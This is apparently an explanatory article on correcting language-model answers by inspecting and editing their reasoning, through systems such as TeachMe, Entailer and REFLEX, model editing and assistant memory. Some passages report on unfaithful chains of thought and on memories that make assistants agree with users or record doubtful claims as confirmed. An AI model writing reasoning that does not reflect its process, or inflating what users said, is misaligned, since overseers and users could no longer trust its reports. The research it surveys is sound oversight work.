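# Correcting language-model answers by inspecting and editing their reasoning

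## What does it mean to correct an answer through its reasoning?

Chat products such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are computer programs trained on a very large body of text that write one fragment at a time. These products can usually give reasons along with an answer. When the answer is wrong, the mistake may be in those reasons, such as a false date or an incorrect sum. A user who spots it can correct only that mistake and have the system answer again.

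The system answers a question and shows the reasoning behind its answer. The user inspects that reasoning and corrects any fault by changing a fact, rewriting a step or adding something that was missing. The system then answers again with the correction as part of its input, and the user can repeat the process if the new answer still looks wrong. Some systems also keep the correction and apply it to later questions, while others use it only for the rest of the conversation. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that covers all of these stages, including keeping corrections for later questions.

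"Supporting reasoning" here means the statements a system shows as grounds for its answer, whether in a list, a diagram or prose. A common form is the chain of thought, which a model writes in ordinary language before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length, and these models can write a hundred sentences or more for one question. The full text is called the reasoning trace, and several large companies show their users only a summary of it. A step is one statement in the supporting reasoning, usually a sentence, and a premise is a statement from which a later step is meant to follow. Regeneration means that the model produces the later steps and the answer again after a correction.

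### The Hubble question

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates reasoning errors with the question of how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. Hubble launched on April 24, 1990 (NASA, *Hubble's 35th Anniversary*), so the answer is 2025 − 1990 = 35. The paper's faulty chain gives the launch year as 1992. The table shows that chain beside the correct one and adds two more ways the reasoning can go wrong.

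| Launch year in the chain | Subtraction in the chain | Answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2025 − 1990 = 35 | 35 | none |
| 1992 | 2025 − 1992 = 33 | 33 | factual error |
| 1990 | 2025 − 1990 = 45 | 45 | logical error |
| 1992 | 2025 − 1992 = 35 | 35 | one of each, cancelling out |

A factual error is a step that states something false about the world or about the question. The chain that ends in 33 has one, the launch year of 1992. Its arithmetic is correct, so 33 is wrong only because it follows from that year. A user who overwrites 33 with 35 corrects the answer but leaves the wrong year in the reasoning.

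In the chain that ends in 45, the facts are right but the subtraction is wrong. This is a logical error, a step that does not follow from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The subtraction can be checked using only its two numbers, without the outside source required to check a launch date. Chen and colleagues' tool, ReasonDiag, separates the two kinds of check in this way, using a web search for factual claims and a formal logic solver for inferences.

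Such slips are harder to find in real traces. A mathematics undergraduate who tried ReasonDiag worked through a 97-step trace with a wrong final answer and found that the error came from a borrowing mistake. The text called for borrowing one from the thousands digit, but the model never reduced that digit.

Even in the Hubble question, the answer 35 depends on the unstated premise that the question asks for the difference between two calendar years. On January 1, 2025, the telescope had been in orbit for 34 years and eight months, so a reader who takes "2025" to mean the first day of the year could defend 34. Such premises often go unwritten, and a user has to notice that one is missing before correcting it.

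### A false answer and its premises

The method relies on a rule of elementary logic. In the standard definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives, an argument is valid if its form rules out a false conclusion whenever all the premises are true. Now suppose that an answer $A$ follows validly from premises $P_1, \dots, P_n$, and that $A$ is false. If all the premises were true, $A$ would be true. It isn't, so at least one premise is false:

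$$\text{from } (P_1 \land \dots \land P_n) \Rightarrow A \ \text{ and } \ \lnot A, \ \text{ infer } \ \lnot P_1 \lor \dots \lor \lnot P_n.$$

Valid steps never lead from true statements to a false one. So if every step in a chain of any length is valid but the final answer is false, the chain must contain a false statement that it did not derive from earlier ones.

Usually the user has not checked that every step is valid, so an inference may also be bad. Pryor writes in *Vocabulary Describing Arguments* that anyone who rejects an argument's conclusion must hold either that a premise is false or that the conclusion does not follow. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues build TeachMe's correction stage on the same two options. The premises in TeachMe are model beliefs, meaning statements that the model affirms when asked whether they are true.

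The rule is more reliable when each step follows strictly from its premises. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues ask for entailment, which means that the conclusion must be true, or clearly follows, if the premises are true. They rely on the looser standard, "clearly follows", and warn that their "proofs" lack the guarantees of formal deduction. Much everyday reasoning is similarly loose. For example, someone might conclude that penguins fly because most birds fly and a penguin is a bird. Both premises are true, so looking for a false one won't reveal the error, which is in the step from the premises to the conclusion.

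Even when every step is valid, the rule establishes only that at least one premise is false, not which ones or how many. Two premises allow three possibilities (either one, or both), and ten allow 1,023. The choice is easy in the Hubble case because the question fixes the year as 2025, so only the launch date can be wrong. In other cases, the user has to bring in outside knowledge or search the chain systematically. Because several premises may be false, correcting one of them can still leave the answer wrong.

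A false answer shows that something went wrong earlier, but a true answer can also come from faulty reasoning. Sanson's logic course notes, *Philosophy 112*, give the argument that some ducks are birds, no birds are mammals, and therefore no ducks are mammals. All three statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises would allow some other ducks to be mammals. Sanson calls the conclusion true "only by accident". The Hubble chain with two cancelling errors also reaches a true answer by accident, and a user who checks only the answer will accept it. If she then asks in what year the telescope turns 40, and the system starts from 1992 again but adds correctly, it will answer 2032, which is two years late.

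### Rejecting, retrying and rewording

Users can more simply reject the answer or ask for another, but both give the system less information than correcting its reasoning does. Rejecting 33 rules out one number without identifying the error, so the system may change the launch year, change the arithmetic, or produce some other number with a new explanation. Asking for another answer provides even less information. The new answer comes from the same model, and if that model tends to give 1992 as Hubble's launch year, it may well start from 1992 again. Even if the new answer is 35, the user can't tell from the number alone whether the reasoning was sound or two errors happened to cancel out.

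Rewording the question is the right remedy when the question was the problem, as it was for the reader who wanted full years as of January 1, but it doesn't correct a false launch date.

Correcting a premise takes the user more work, because she has to read the reasoning and know or find out something about its content. But she can do it without knowing the answer. Someone who doesn't know how many years have passed can still look up when a telescope went into space. The correction is also a definite claim, which a second person can check. However, a mistaken correction to a sound step may turn a right answer into a wrong one.

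### Origins

The idea is older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned with if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. One, MYCIN, named the likely causes of a patient's infection and recommended antibiotics. Davis (1977), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, presented TEIRESIAS, a companion program that let a medical expert repair such a system's rules in a restricted form of English, without a programmer. A later journal article, Davis (1979), includes a complete session with MYCIN.

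In that session MYCIN has named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as likely organisms. The expert objects to *Pseudomonas* and says two others are missing. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, Rule 184, which gives weak evidence (a weight of 0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism's category is unknown and it is a gram-negative, facultative rod. The expert accepts the rule but says its first clause should have failed, because MYCIN should have been able to classify the organism as one of the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays two rules that could have established that category and marks the clause that made each one fail. The expert finds nothing wrong with either, decides that a rule is missing, and types one in. TEIRESIAS misinterprets parts of it, the expert corrects the interpretation, and the program reruns the case from the stored answers. The new results include the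 two missing organisms and no longer include *Pseudomonas*. The new rule stays in MYCIN's knowledge base with its author, its date and the reason for adding it.

The fault in this session differs from all those in the Hubble table. MYCIN lacked a piece of knowledge, and "category unknown" was an accurate record of that gap. The expert found no false rule or bad inference. Davis could be confident that the remedy lay in the rules because he assumed that MYCIN's inference machinery was already sound. He had also created the fault himself by deleting a working rule, so the session demonstrates the mechanism but gives little idea of how experts fared with faults that nobody had planted. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues later judged that TEIRESIAS and a similar system from 1987 were early attempts that had limited success.

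Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, carried the idea over to programs that learn from examples and may contain no readable rules for anyone to edit. In explanatory interactive learning, the program picks an example, predicts its label and shows which parts of the example weighed most in the prediction, such as certain words of a document or certain pixels of an image. If the label is wrong, the user supplies the right one. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, a case that Teso and Kersting call "right for the wrong reasons", the user marks the irrelevant parts. Their method turns those marks into extra training examples: copies of the original with the same label and, for instance, random values in the marked places, so that those places no longer help to predict anything. Then the program retrains. (In the loop for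 language models the correction can simply go into the model's input, with no retraining.)

One of their experiments shows why correcting answers alone is not always enough. The task was to classify images of five by five coloured pixels. Two rules could define a positive image, one about the four corners and the other about three pixels at the top. The data contained only images on which the rules agreed, so no quantity of labels could show which one was intended. Correcting the explanations did steer the program toward whichever rule the experimenters had picked when it used a classifier suited to rules about a few pixels, but a standard classifier hardly responded. The corrections came from a simulated user and were always right and complete, whereas real users will sometimes make mistakes or leave things out.

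### Why overseers look at reasons as well as results

A test measures a system's performance only on the cases it includes. Teso and Kersting added a small patch to a corner of each of 70,000 pictures of fashion products. The patch's shade indicated the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network reached 97.8% accuracy on the training pictures but 48.2% on the test pictures. An overseer who saw only the training accuracy would have thought the network excellent, but an explanation that highlighted the patch would have revealed the problem. Adding one corrective copy of each training picture raised test accuracy to 82.1%, and adding five copies of each raised it to 85.8%.

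Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in plant research in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations*. In their approach, a scientist revises the model by giving feedback on its explanations. They compare networks that exploit accidental features of a dataset to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it.

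Explanations also change what people conclude from identical results. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three sessions in which a program made the same predictions about the same small images. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the program had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the program's explanations settled on the right pixels, and fell to 12% when they never did. The study was a questionnaire given to a small group about a toy problem, and the students didn't correct anything themselves, but both shifts were in the right direction.

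Chen and colleagues say a language model's readable trace can help catch misbehaviour early, help users judge how far to trust an answer, and help steer what the model produces. Eight of the nine users they surveyed said they reviewed traces "sometimes" or "often", though the team had recruited them for their familiarity with reasoning models. Inspecting the trace matters most when an overseer cannot check the result, either because nobody knows the answer yet or because checking it would mean redoing the work. The reasoning steps may then be the only part the overseer can inspect.

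The value of inspecting reasoning steps depends on where they came from. TEIRESIAS used a record of the rules that MYCIN had run. A chain of thought, however, is text the model wrote, and it may or may not be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. A user cannot determine whether it is faithful by reading it more carefully.

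## How can a user correct what a model believes, and does it last?

Correcting a step helps only if the step influences the answer. One way to ensure this is to choose the answer by scoring the reasoning behind each option. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) presents a question-answering system that does this. TeachMe uses the same model to write and score its reasoning.

### Building a proof backwards

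Entailer first turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement. For example, the question of whether a magnet will stick to a belt buckle or a wooden table becomes "A magnet will stick to a belt buckle" and "A magnet will stick to a wooden table". A single language model then writes premises that might entail each statement. The same model scores, from 0 to 1, whether each premise is true and whether the statement follows from the premises. In the most accurate setup, the model writes six sets of premises for each option. Entailer drops any set that contains a score below 0.5 and keeps the set with the highest product of scores.

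Entailer then treats each premise as a new statement to prove, so the tree grows backwards from the answer to its grounds, and from there to the grounds for those. Every statement $N$ in the tree has a direct score, $s_d$, which is the model's verdict when asked whether $N$ is true. A statement with premises $p_1, \dots, p_n$ also has a proof score, $s_r$, which multiplies the premises' scores by the score of the inference, $s_e$. The overall score $s$ is the larger of the two:

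$$s_r(N) = s_e \times s(p_1) \times \dots \times s(p_n), \qquad s(N) = \max\{s_d(N),\, s_r(N)\}.$$

A branch grows only if new premises raise the score. The model was unsure whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, but it was confident that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity, so a proof helped. It was already confident that Jupiter is the largest planet, so adding premises helped little.

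The scores are useful only if the model can recognise a bad argument. To train it to do this, Tafjord and colleagues used an earlier version to generate proofs of wrong answers. One proof was that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers marked the false premises and faulty inferences, and the researchers trained the scorer on these labels.

### What changes when a user refutes a premise

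Take the statement "A penny is magnetic", with invented scores. The model gives it a direct score of 0.60. It also offers two premises, "A penny is made of metal" (0.90) and "Metals are magnetic" (0.80), and scores the inference at 0.95. The proof score is

$$0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.684,$$

which beats 0.60, so Entailer keeps the premises and gives the statement 0.684.

Suppose a user objects that not all metals are magnetic, and the model, with this objection in its input, scores the second premise at 0.10. The product drops to about 0.09, the proof no longer counts, and the statement returns to its direct score of 0.60. Any score below about 0.70 for that premise would have had the same effect.

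The user has removed the model's stated reason for "A penny is magnetic", but the model still affirms that statement. If the statement was a premise for the answer "A magnet can attract a penny", that answer's score falls by only 12%, because one of the factors multiplied to produce it drops from 0.684 to 0.60. That may be too little for another answer to overtake it. To change the answer, the user may also have to refute "A penny is magnetic".

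(The rule of taking the larger score is a slight simplification. In the detailed algorithm, a direct score below 0.5 counts as confidence that the statement is false, so a direct score of 0.1 would outweigh the proof score of 0.684.)

The fallback applies only below the top of the tree. For the answer itself, Entailer requires at least one step of proof. TeachMe likewise compares the proofs for all the options and chooses the answer whose proof scores highest. An answer whose premises a user has refuted therefore needs another proof to be chosen, however strongly the model affirms it directly. If no option has an acceptable proof, TeachMe reports that it cannot find an answer.

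Tafjord and colleagues also tried letting a confident direct answer override the proofs. The selected answer then differed from the one with the best proof on 16.8% of questions from OBQA, a set of elementary science questions, and on 14.2% from QuaRTz, which asks about relationships such as how one quantity changes with another. Accuracy did not improve significantly, so requiring a proof seems to have reduced it little, if at all. Answers chosen by proof were right 75.2% of the time on OBQA and 75.4% on QuaRTz, compared with 75.2% and 74.1% for direct answers. Generating proofs was slow, taking about 80 seconds per question for one-step proofs and 360 seconds for proofs of up to three steps.

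### What "faithful" and "truthful" mean here

Tafjord and colleagues call a proof "faithful" if the answer follows from it, and they point out that Entailer always selects the answer with the highest-scoring proof. This claim covers only the procedure around the model and does not explain why the network gives "Metals are magnetic" a score of 0.80. Tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness examine a broader claim, that the text reflects the whole process behind the answer.

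They call a proof "truthful" if the model affirms the statements in it. A truthful proof can therefore contain false statements, and it is most useful for correcting the model when it does, because it shows the user what the model mistakenly believes.

Tafjord and colleagues tested whether people could follow Entailer's proofs by asking six annotators from their own institute to compare one-step proofs with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system. The annotators, who did not know that the explanations came from two systems, judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of pairs and Macaw's in 23%, and rated about 90% of Entailer's premises correct.

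All 100 pairs explained correct answers, however, and a user who corrects a system spends most of her time on wrong ones. A separate analysis of the 51 OBQA questions on which Entailer's proof led to a wrong answer, although the model's direct answer was right, gives a better idea of what she would see. False beliefs, such as the claim that desert plants grow closer together to conserve water, caused 33% of these errors. Another 20% came from faulty questions, and the remaining 47% came from faulty reasoning, including near-repetitions of the conclusion and rules that ignored exceptions. In one proof, the premises that seeds are often found inside fruits and that a strawberry is a fruit led to the conclusion that seeds are often found inside a strawberry. Marking a premise false would not be the natural way to fix most of these errors.

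### Removing contradictions without a user

Some false beliefs contradict other things the model affirms, and a program can find those contradictions by itself. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes one such program, REFLEX, which builds on Entailer. For each question, REFLEX collects the statements behind every possible answer, along with their negations, and connects them with three kinds of rules: certain premises entail a conclusion, a statement and its negation should not both be true, and one answer option should be true. The resulting graph has over 350 nodes on average.

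Each statement starts with the model's verdict, true or false, and its confidence in that verdict. Reversing a verdict adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the confidence in the rule. A MaxSAT solver, a standard optimisation program, then finds the combination of verdicts with the lowest total penalty. The solver often reverses just one weak belief, but reversing two very weak beliefs can add a smaller penalty than reversing one stronger belief.

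In one of the paper's examples, the model answered that heating ice melts it and that melting ice results in a puddle, but also that heating ice will not leave a puddle. The solver reversed the last of these, which gave the right answer.

The penny shows how the same procedure can go wrong. If the two premises and the inference stay the same but the model denies, with a confidence of 0.60, that a penny is magnetic, the premises contradict that denial. Reversing the denial carries a penalty of 0.60, compared with 0.80 for reversing "Metals are magnetic" and more than 0.80 for either of the other two repairs. The solver therefore reverses the correct belief and keeps the false one. Kassner and colleagues found a real case in which the model correctly denied that river deltas always provide fresh water, until two false premises that it held with high confidence overturned the denial.

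Consistency is the share of rules whose conclusion the system accepts, among those whose premises it accepts. REFLEX raised it from between 86% and 88% to about 96% on three sets of science questions. Accuracy hardly changed, from 79.4% to 79.9%, 74.0% to 75.0% and 80.2% to 80.0%. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved a false belief that the solver had left in place, and about 30% lacked a rule that the answer needed. For instance, REFLEX missed that a person with two lungs can survive losing one.

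A user can supply knowledge that the model lacks. Kassner and colleagues suggest using the graph to show people the model's least certain beliefs, but they did not test this with users.

### Teaching a system about pennies

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues let users correct their system, TeachMe. In their main example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers that it can, because a magnet can attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe tries again, starting from this fact, but gives the same answer, now on the premise that a magnet can attract copper. The user marks that premise false, and TeachMe concludes that a magnet cannot attract a penny.

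The belief about copper did not appear in the first explanation. The system showed it only after the user had fixed another fault, so she could not have corrected it earlier.

TeachMe then stores both facts, that a penny is made of copper and that a magnet cannot attract copper, in its memory, which is a list of English sentences. When the user later asks about a copper pan, TeachMe finds the second fact and answers correctly on the first try. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what it writes, do not change.

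Users can mark facts false. If TeachMe finds no acceptable proof, it lists the facts it considered, and users can also choose one of these or supply another. The table shows the possible actions and how often eight users took each one in an experiment described below.

| Action | What the user does | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Use a new fact | Types in a fact to build the proof on | 37% |
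| A fact is missing | Types in something the explanation left out | 24% |
| A fact is false | Rejects a premise | 12% |
| Use an old fact | Picks a fact that TeachMe had considered | 10% |
| A fact is true | Affirms a statement that TeachMe had rejected | 6% |
| Bad reasoning | Accepts the premises but rejects the inference | 5% |
| A fact is irrelevant | Rejects a premise as beside the point | 5% |

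Users typed in a fact in about three-fifths of their actions and rejected a false premise in only an eighth. They were mostly supplying facts the system had left out, which requires more knowledge than spotting a falsehood on the screen. Some exchanges required users to both criticize the reasoning and add a fact. In one, TeachMe answered that migrating animals find their way by GPS satellites, because they need to find locations and GPS satellites can be used to find locations. Both premises are true, so the user rejected the inference, and then had to add that these animals have an internal magnetic compass before TeachMe chose the right option.

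For each new question, TeachMe retrieves up to five sentences from memory with BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. It adds all of them to the model's input, where they may influence the premises the model writes. For each answer option, TeachMe also makes the model start one proof with each retrieved sentence and write one more with no prescribed start. With five sentences and four answer options, this gives 24 proofs to compare.

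Forcing a sentence into a proof ensures that the model considers it, but not that the model chooses that proof. The model still scores every premise, including those from users. For one test question, TeachMe built a good proof on the stored fact that xylem carries water from a plant's roots to its leaves. The scorer gave this true premise a score of 0.045, and TeachMe chose a proof for a wrong answer.

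### Did the teaching carry over?

The larger of two experiments used a simulated user, a program that supplies corrections in place of a person. The program went through the training questions in OBQA and QuaRTz. Whenever TeachMe answered wrongly, the program added one central fact from the dataset's reference explanation to TeachMe's memory. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues then tested TeachMe on new questions without further help.

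Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OBQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. Giving TeachMe the central fact for every training question, including those it had answered correctly, would have added only about one point more. The same model scored 75.2% on OBQA and 74.1% on QuaRTz when it answered directly, without proofs or teaching, so TeachMe ended only 1.8 points ahead on each dataset.

Transfer was also easier than it would be for an arbitrary new question, because many training and test questions depended on the same central facts. OBQA already had this overlap. It had been deliberately removed from QuaRTz, so Dalvi Mishra and colleagues split that dataset's questions again to restore it. The experiment needed some overlap, since a fact about magnets will not help with a question about birds.

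The net gain on OBQA is also much smaller than the number of answers that changed. TeachMe answered 363 of the 500 test questions correctly before teaching and 385 after. It got 74 newly right, so about 52 answers must have gone from right to wrong. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 newly correct answers and found that 12 rested on an irrelevant fact and an incoherent proof that happened to support the right option.

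They also examined 50 questions that stored feedback had failed to help. In 54%, the needed fact was in memory but the search did not find it. In 24%, the fact was not in memory. In 12%, the system retrieved the fact but ignored it or produced a bad proof, and in 10% it built a good proof but chose a worse one. In a separate check, the right fact was among the top five search results for only 51% of questions, and among the top ten for 59%. The weakest part of TeachMe was thus an ordinary search method, which developers could replace without changing the language model.

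The second experiment used eight people from the research team's organisation. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues picked 31 OBQA questions that depended on five central facts and were hard for TeachMe. Each person taught the system with five of the questions, one for each fact, and the other 26 were the test. Teaching took 19 minutes on average and about 2.7 actions per question. Afterwards TeachMe answered 97% of the teaching questions correctly, and its score on the test questions rose from 38% to 55%.

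Across the eight users, 41 test answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. One of the seven questions asked which option uses gills to breathe water. TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon. After teaching, the search returned a user's remark that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate. The remark has nothing to do with gills, but it changed the scores enough that TeachMe chose penguins instead.

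The experiment shows that people can do what the simulated user did, and that the facts they write can help with related questions. The size of the gain is weak evidence of how much users would gain in ordinary use, because the system did badly on the 26 questions to begin with, and all of them depended on facts that the users had just been teaching. The 17-point improvement is about four more correct answers per user.

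### Changing the model's weights

TeachMe's memories never exceeded about 2,000 facts, and Dalvi Mishra and colleagues thought developers might eventually retrain the model on them. This would remove the need for the search that often failed. The two main ways to put corrections into a model's weights are model editing, which changes selected weights to alter particular facts, and further training, which adjusts the model on a larger set of corrected examples.

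Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, set out four tests for an edit. If the edit teaches a model that magnets do not attract copper, the model should say so when asked in the edit's wording (reliability) and in different wording (generalisation). It should answer unrelated questions as before (locality) and infer consequences, such as that a magnet will not stick to a copper pan (portability). TeachMe's users wanted portability most, and Ren and colleagues note that many studies of editing have left it out.

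One study compared methods that change a model's weights with a simple alternative that leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves the new fact when a question needs it. Retrieval did better in every condition tested, and changing the weights consistently damaged the model's core abilities.

Their explanation starts from how a model represents text. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, turns each input into a list of 4,096 numbers. Across many inputs, these lists vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose an edit shifts the list by $c_k$ in direction $k$. Ren and colleagues compare the shift with the typical size of the signal in that direction, which is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ inputs:

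$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

A shift of 1 gives a ratio of 0.01 if the typical signal is 100, but a ratio of 100 if the typical signal is 0.01, in which case the edit overwhelms the original signal. In layer 30 of the Llama model, the largest $\sigma_k$ is about 128 million times the smallest non-zero one, so even a small edit can be many times larger than the weakest signals, and each further edit adds another shift.

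The formula shows where a model is fragile, but not whether the damage matters. A direction with almost no signal may carry nothing important, and Ren and colleagues say they don't assume otherwise. The case against editing depends more on their performance tests.

Other work has found that edits often work less well than they appear to. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edited models with ordinary question answering on questions they had got wrong before editing, which is close to what happens when a user corrects an error. Every method did markedly worse than under the usual tests of editing. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added negated questions. For example, a model edited to answer "English" when asked what language someone speaks should not also answer "English" when asked what language the person does not speak. The paper concludes from such tests that most of the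 apparent success came from shortcuts that push the model towards a particular output.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that edited models still contained the old facts. Blocking a small set of weights brought them back, including facts that weren't used to choose those weights. The edits also failed to spread to related knowledge. These results suggest that a user who edits a model to correct a false belief hides the belief without removing it.

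*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports little damage from editing two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Average performance on six general tests stayed within 0.5 percentage points of the original for one model and within 1.8 points for the other. Each test answer was a single text fragment, so the tests would not reveal a loss in extended reasoning.

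*EngramEdit* (2026) stores revised facts in a separate memory component inside the model. When a chain of thought mentions one of these facts, the component supplies the revised version, which later steps can use. The paper reports that this method outperformed its rivals through 5,000 successive edits and on questions needing four linked facts. The component might avoid both TeachMe's unreliable search and the side effects of editing shared weights. However, the results come from standard sets of edited facts, and users' corrections are likely to be vaguer and more closely linked to one another.

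### Training on corrected reasoning

Further training can in principle teach a model individual facts and also how to reason about a kind of question. Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*, tried this on two tasks. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether the voice of the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* is still alive. In Sports Understanding, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Over nearly a month, ten annotators reviewed 1,565 model-written explanations from the first task and 796 from the second. They corrected the explanations, labelled the type of error and described what was wrong. Missing facts were the most common fault in both tasks, as TeachMe's users also found.

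Joshi and colleagues then trained another model, Llama 2, on this material in several ways. Their simplest method raised accuracy on Sports Understanding from 59.7% to 74.7%. On StrategyQA, the same method raised accuracy only from 60.4% to 60.8%, and a method that revised a first draft lowered it to 55.5%. Leaving out the error labels or the descriptions made little difference, which suggests that the corrected explanations accounted for most of the improvement.

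The contrast may arise because the sports questions repeatedly draw on similar knowledge, such as which terms belong to which game, while StrategyQA questions vary widely in topic. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, training on corrections helps because later questions resemble the corrected ones, which is also why TeachMe's memory helped.

The training also changed how well the model judged explanations. Before training, Llama 2 flagged only 9.7% of faulty StrategyQA explanations and passed 92.0% of the sound ones. After training, it flagged every faulty explanation but passed only 29.3% of the sound ones. Its overall accuracy was 89.5%, but flagging every explanation would have scored 85.7%, because that share contained an error. The test included only about two dozen sound explanations, but wrongly flagging sound explanations is a plausible side effect of training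 on a collection that consists mostly of mistakes.

The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends storing facts that change quickly or need a traceable source in an external memory, using model editing for small, unambiguous corrections, and reserving further training for broad knowledge that stays fairly stable. By this advice, a single user's corrections mostly belong in an external memory, where she can read and delete them. Updating such a memory also avoids full retraining, according to another survey, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025).

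### When a stored fact meets the model's own beliefs

External memory leaves the old belief in the weights, where it can conflict with the stored correction during reasoning. *CRANE* (2026) studied models that reason about images and gave them facts that the image seemed to contradict. In a typical reasoning trace, the model described the image, acknowledged the conflict, and then rejected the supplied fact. Qwen2.5-VL's score for using supplied facts fell from 23.7% in normal cases to 6.1% in conflicting ones. TeachMe's forced proofs guard against a different failure, in which the model overlooks the fact.

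Giving a model a new fact can also change parts of its reasoning that should stay the same. If a company gets a new head and a question asks where its head was born, the name in the reasoning should change, but the plan should still be to find the head and then the birthplace. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) scored how similar the plans were before and after such changes, with 1.00 meaning identical. None of the methods it tested, one of which changed the model's weights, scored above 0.65.

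Models may cope better if developers train them to work with an external store from the start. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes KBEVO, which reasons over a structured collection of facts. When the researchers replaced the facts behind 100 questions, and then behind 356, with invented ones that contradicted what the model had learned in training, KBEVO used the replacements in multi-step reasoning without retraining. It also stayed well ahead of Search-R1, a comparison system. The replacement facts were consistent with one another, which may not be true of a memory full of users' remarks.

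### Memory in current assistants

Today's assistants keep similar memories, though mostly to remember the user rather than to correct the model. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT may extract memories at each turn, and Claude at the end of each session. Many deployed systems then put all the memories into the input of every new conversation. This avoids TeachMe's main failure, in which the search misses the relevant sentence, but it also gives the model every irrelevant one. *PersistBench* measures two resulting problems: memories that affect answers on unrelated subjects, and memories that make a model more inclined to agree with the user.

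The assistant usually decides what to write down. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user makes a questionable claim in one conversation and asks neutral questions in another. In one case, a user insists that discarding belongings is never correct and asks for a method called Sentimental Archiving. The assistant records this as a preference. In a new conversation, the user requests a decluttering guide for a client, and the assistant tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

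The study ran 1,600 such tasks on each combination of 16 models and two agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model keep notes and use tools. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of cases if the assistant had saved it and in 35.6% if it had not. Newer models relied on the claim much less often. Under one framework, the overall rate was about 71% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for GPT-6-Sol. A saved note still more than doubled the rate among newer models.

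The assistant chose which claims to save, so part of the gap between saved and unsaved claims may reflect which ones it was already more likely to accept. But when Mao and colleagues strongly instructed one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save claims, its failure rate returned to the level of runs with no saved note. Editing the stored note also worked better than correcting the assistant in conversation. It reduced failures on questions in the same subject area from 36.3% to 30.3% under one framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% under the other. The reduction was small, probably because MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of its runs, so most runs had no note to edit.

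These claims were deliberately dubious, and how models should tell a bad correction from a good one is a separate problem. How a claim gets into memory matters for good corrections too. In 38.8% of runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found a more extreme version of this in an audit of two agents' memories, where 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that the user had never accepted appeared as confirmed information. Someone who says "perhaps the launch was in 1990" may later find the assistant treating the date as settled.

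A note can also omit the conditions under which it is true. TeachMe's stored fact that a penny is made of copper would mislead a user with a British penny minted since late 1992. Those pennies have a steel core, so a magnet attracts them. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues anticipated such conflicts between users or between contexts, but did not build a way to resolve them.

*MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that tries to record the scope of a correction. It sorts corrections into three kinds: those that matter only for the current task, which it does not store permanently; those that apply in a particular situation, which it stores with the conditions for applying them; and those that should last. An academic search tool described in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) has a simpler rule. It ties each correction to one workspace. Every time the tool regenerates its text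 there, it adds the correction to the input, with an instruction to use the user's wording and leave out the original.

There is less evidence on what happens as corrections accumulate and users revise them. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out that LongMemEval, a common test of long-term memory, spreads its updates over at most two sessions before a question, and PersonaMem, another test, over at most three. A person who uses an assistant for a year could easily change the same fact more often than that.

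## Does the reasoning on screen show what produced the answer?

Entailer selects the answer with the best-scoring proof, so its answer depends on its supporting reasoning. Chat assistants have no such rule, so their answers need not depend on the chain of thought that comes first.

Suppose an assistant writes that Hubble launched in 1990, subtracts 1990 from 2025, and answers 35. A user can check the reasoning by looking up the date and redoing the subtraction. She can also check that the answer follows from the reasoning, as an answer of 34 would not. But she cannot tell from the text whether the reasoning produced the answer. The text would be the same if the model had learned from articles about the telescope's 35th anniversary that 35 goes with 2025, and had written the subtraction only because explanations usually contain one.

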